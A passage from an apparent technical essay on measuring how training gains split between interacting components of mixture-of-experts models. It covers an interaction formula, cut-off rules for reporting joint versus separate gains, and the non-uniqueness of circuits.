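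Two experts whose outputs are added together resemble the two bricklayers. A router and an expert are more like the man with the mortar and the man with the bricks, because the gate multiplies the expert's output. So does each link in a chain. Whether separate figures are still useful depends on how strongly the components interact, which we can measure as

$$\text{interaction}(a, b) = G(a \text{ and } b \text{ learn}) - G(\text{only } a \text{ learns}) - G(\text{only } b \text{ learns})$$

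where G is the gain from training. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) applies a similar formula to the inputs of models that control robots. A positive result suggests that the two complement each other, and a negative one suggests that they overlap or that one suppresses the other.

In the toy layer, the interaction between the experts is −0.0011, a quarter the size of expert two's gain alone, so it is fair to report a separate figure for each expert. In the earlier chain, where the loss is 1 − ab and both weights start at zero, the whole gain comes from the interaction between them. The Shapley value would give each weight 50 per cent, which would hide this.

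The sign can depend on the measure here too. Training expert one and the router together raises the toy layer's output by slightly more than the sum of their separate effects, but lowers the loss by slightly less. So it is best to choose the measure before running the test.

A reasonable, though somewhat arbitrary, cut-off is half of the smaller separate gain. If the interaction is positive and larger than the cut-off, and this holds across seeds, the report should say that training reinforced the components jointly and give the gains for each alone and for both. If the interaction is negative and its size exceeds the cut-off, the components can largely replace each other, and the report should say that either alone was nearly enough. With more than two components, the same comparison applies to the whole set and its parts.

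Even a clear division applies only to the run that produced it. Lewontin argues that the share of variation due to genes changes with the range of environments in the population, so it is not a fixed fact about how genes work. Similarly, the toy layer's shares of 79, 14 and 7 per cent would have been very different if its gates had started equal.

### When no level is privileged

A whole model contains its circuits, and a circuit may contain parts of several experts, so claims about different levels can all be true. The best level depends on the question, as it does for the units of selection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. If training only the arithmetic circuit gives 9 of the 10 points, and most of the circuit's changed weights are inside expert 5, then "training reinforced the circuit" and "training reinforced expert 5" describe much of the same change. The circuit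 is the better answer for explaining how the model adds, and the expert is better for deciding which weights to save.

There may also be no single right answer about the circuit itself. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list every possible circuit for simple logical tasks. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Larger models may be different, but nobody can list all their circuits to check. If two circuits pass the same tests and predict the same results for altered training, choosing between them would be arbitrary.

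This differs from an undecided result, which a test that nobody has run could settle. A report of an undecided result should name the remaining explanations and the test that would separate them. For the arithmetic example, it might read: "Training raised accuracy by 10 points in all five runs. Training only the router gave 2 points, training only expert 5 gave 3, and training both gave 9, so training reinforced them jointly. We have not tested whether expert 5's response to equals signs contributed. Suppressing that response during training, with a matched control, would show whether it did."
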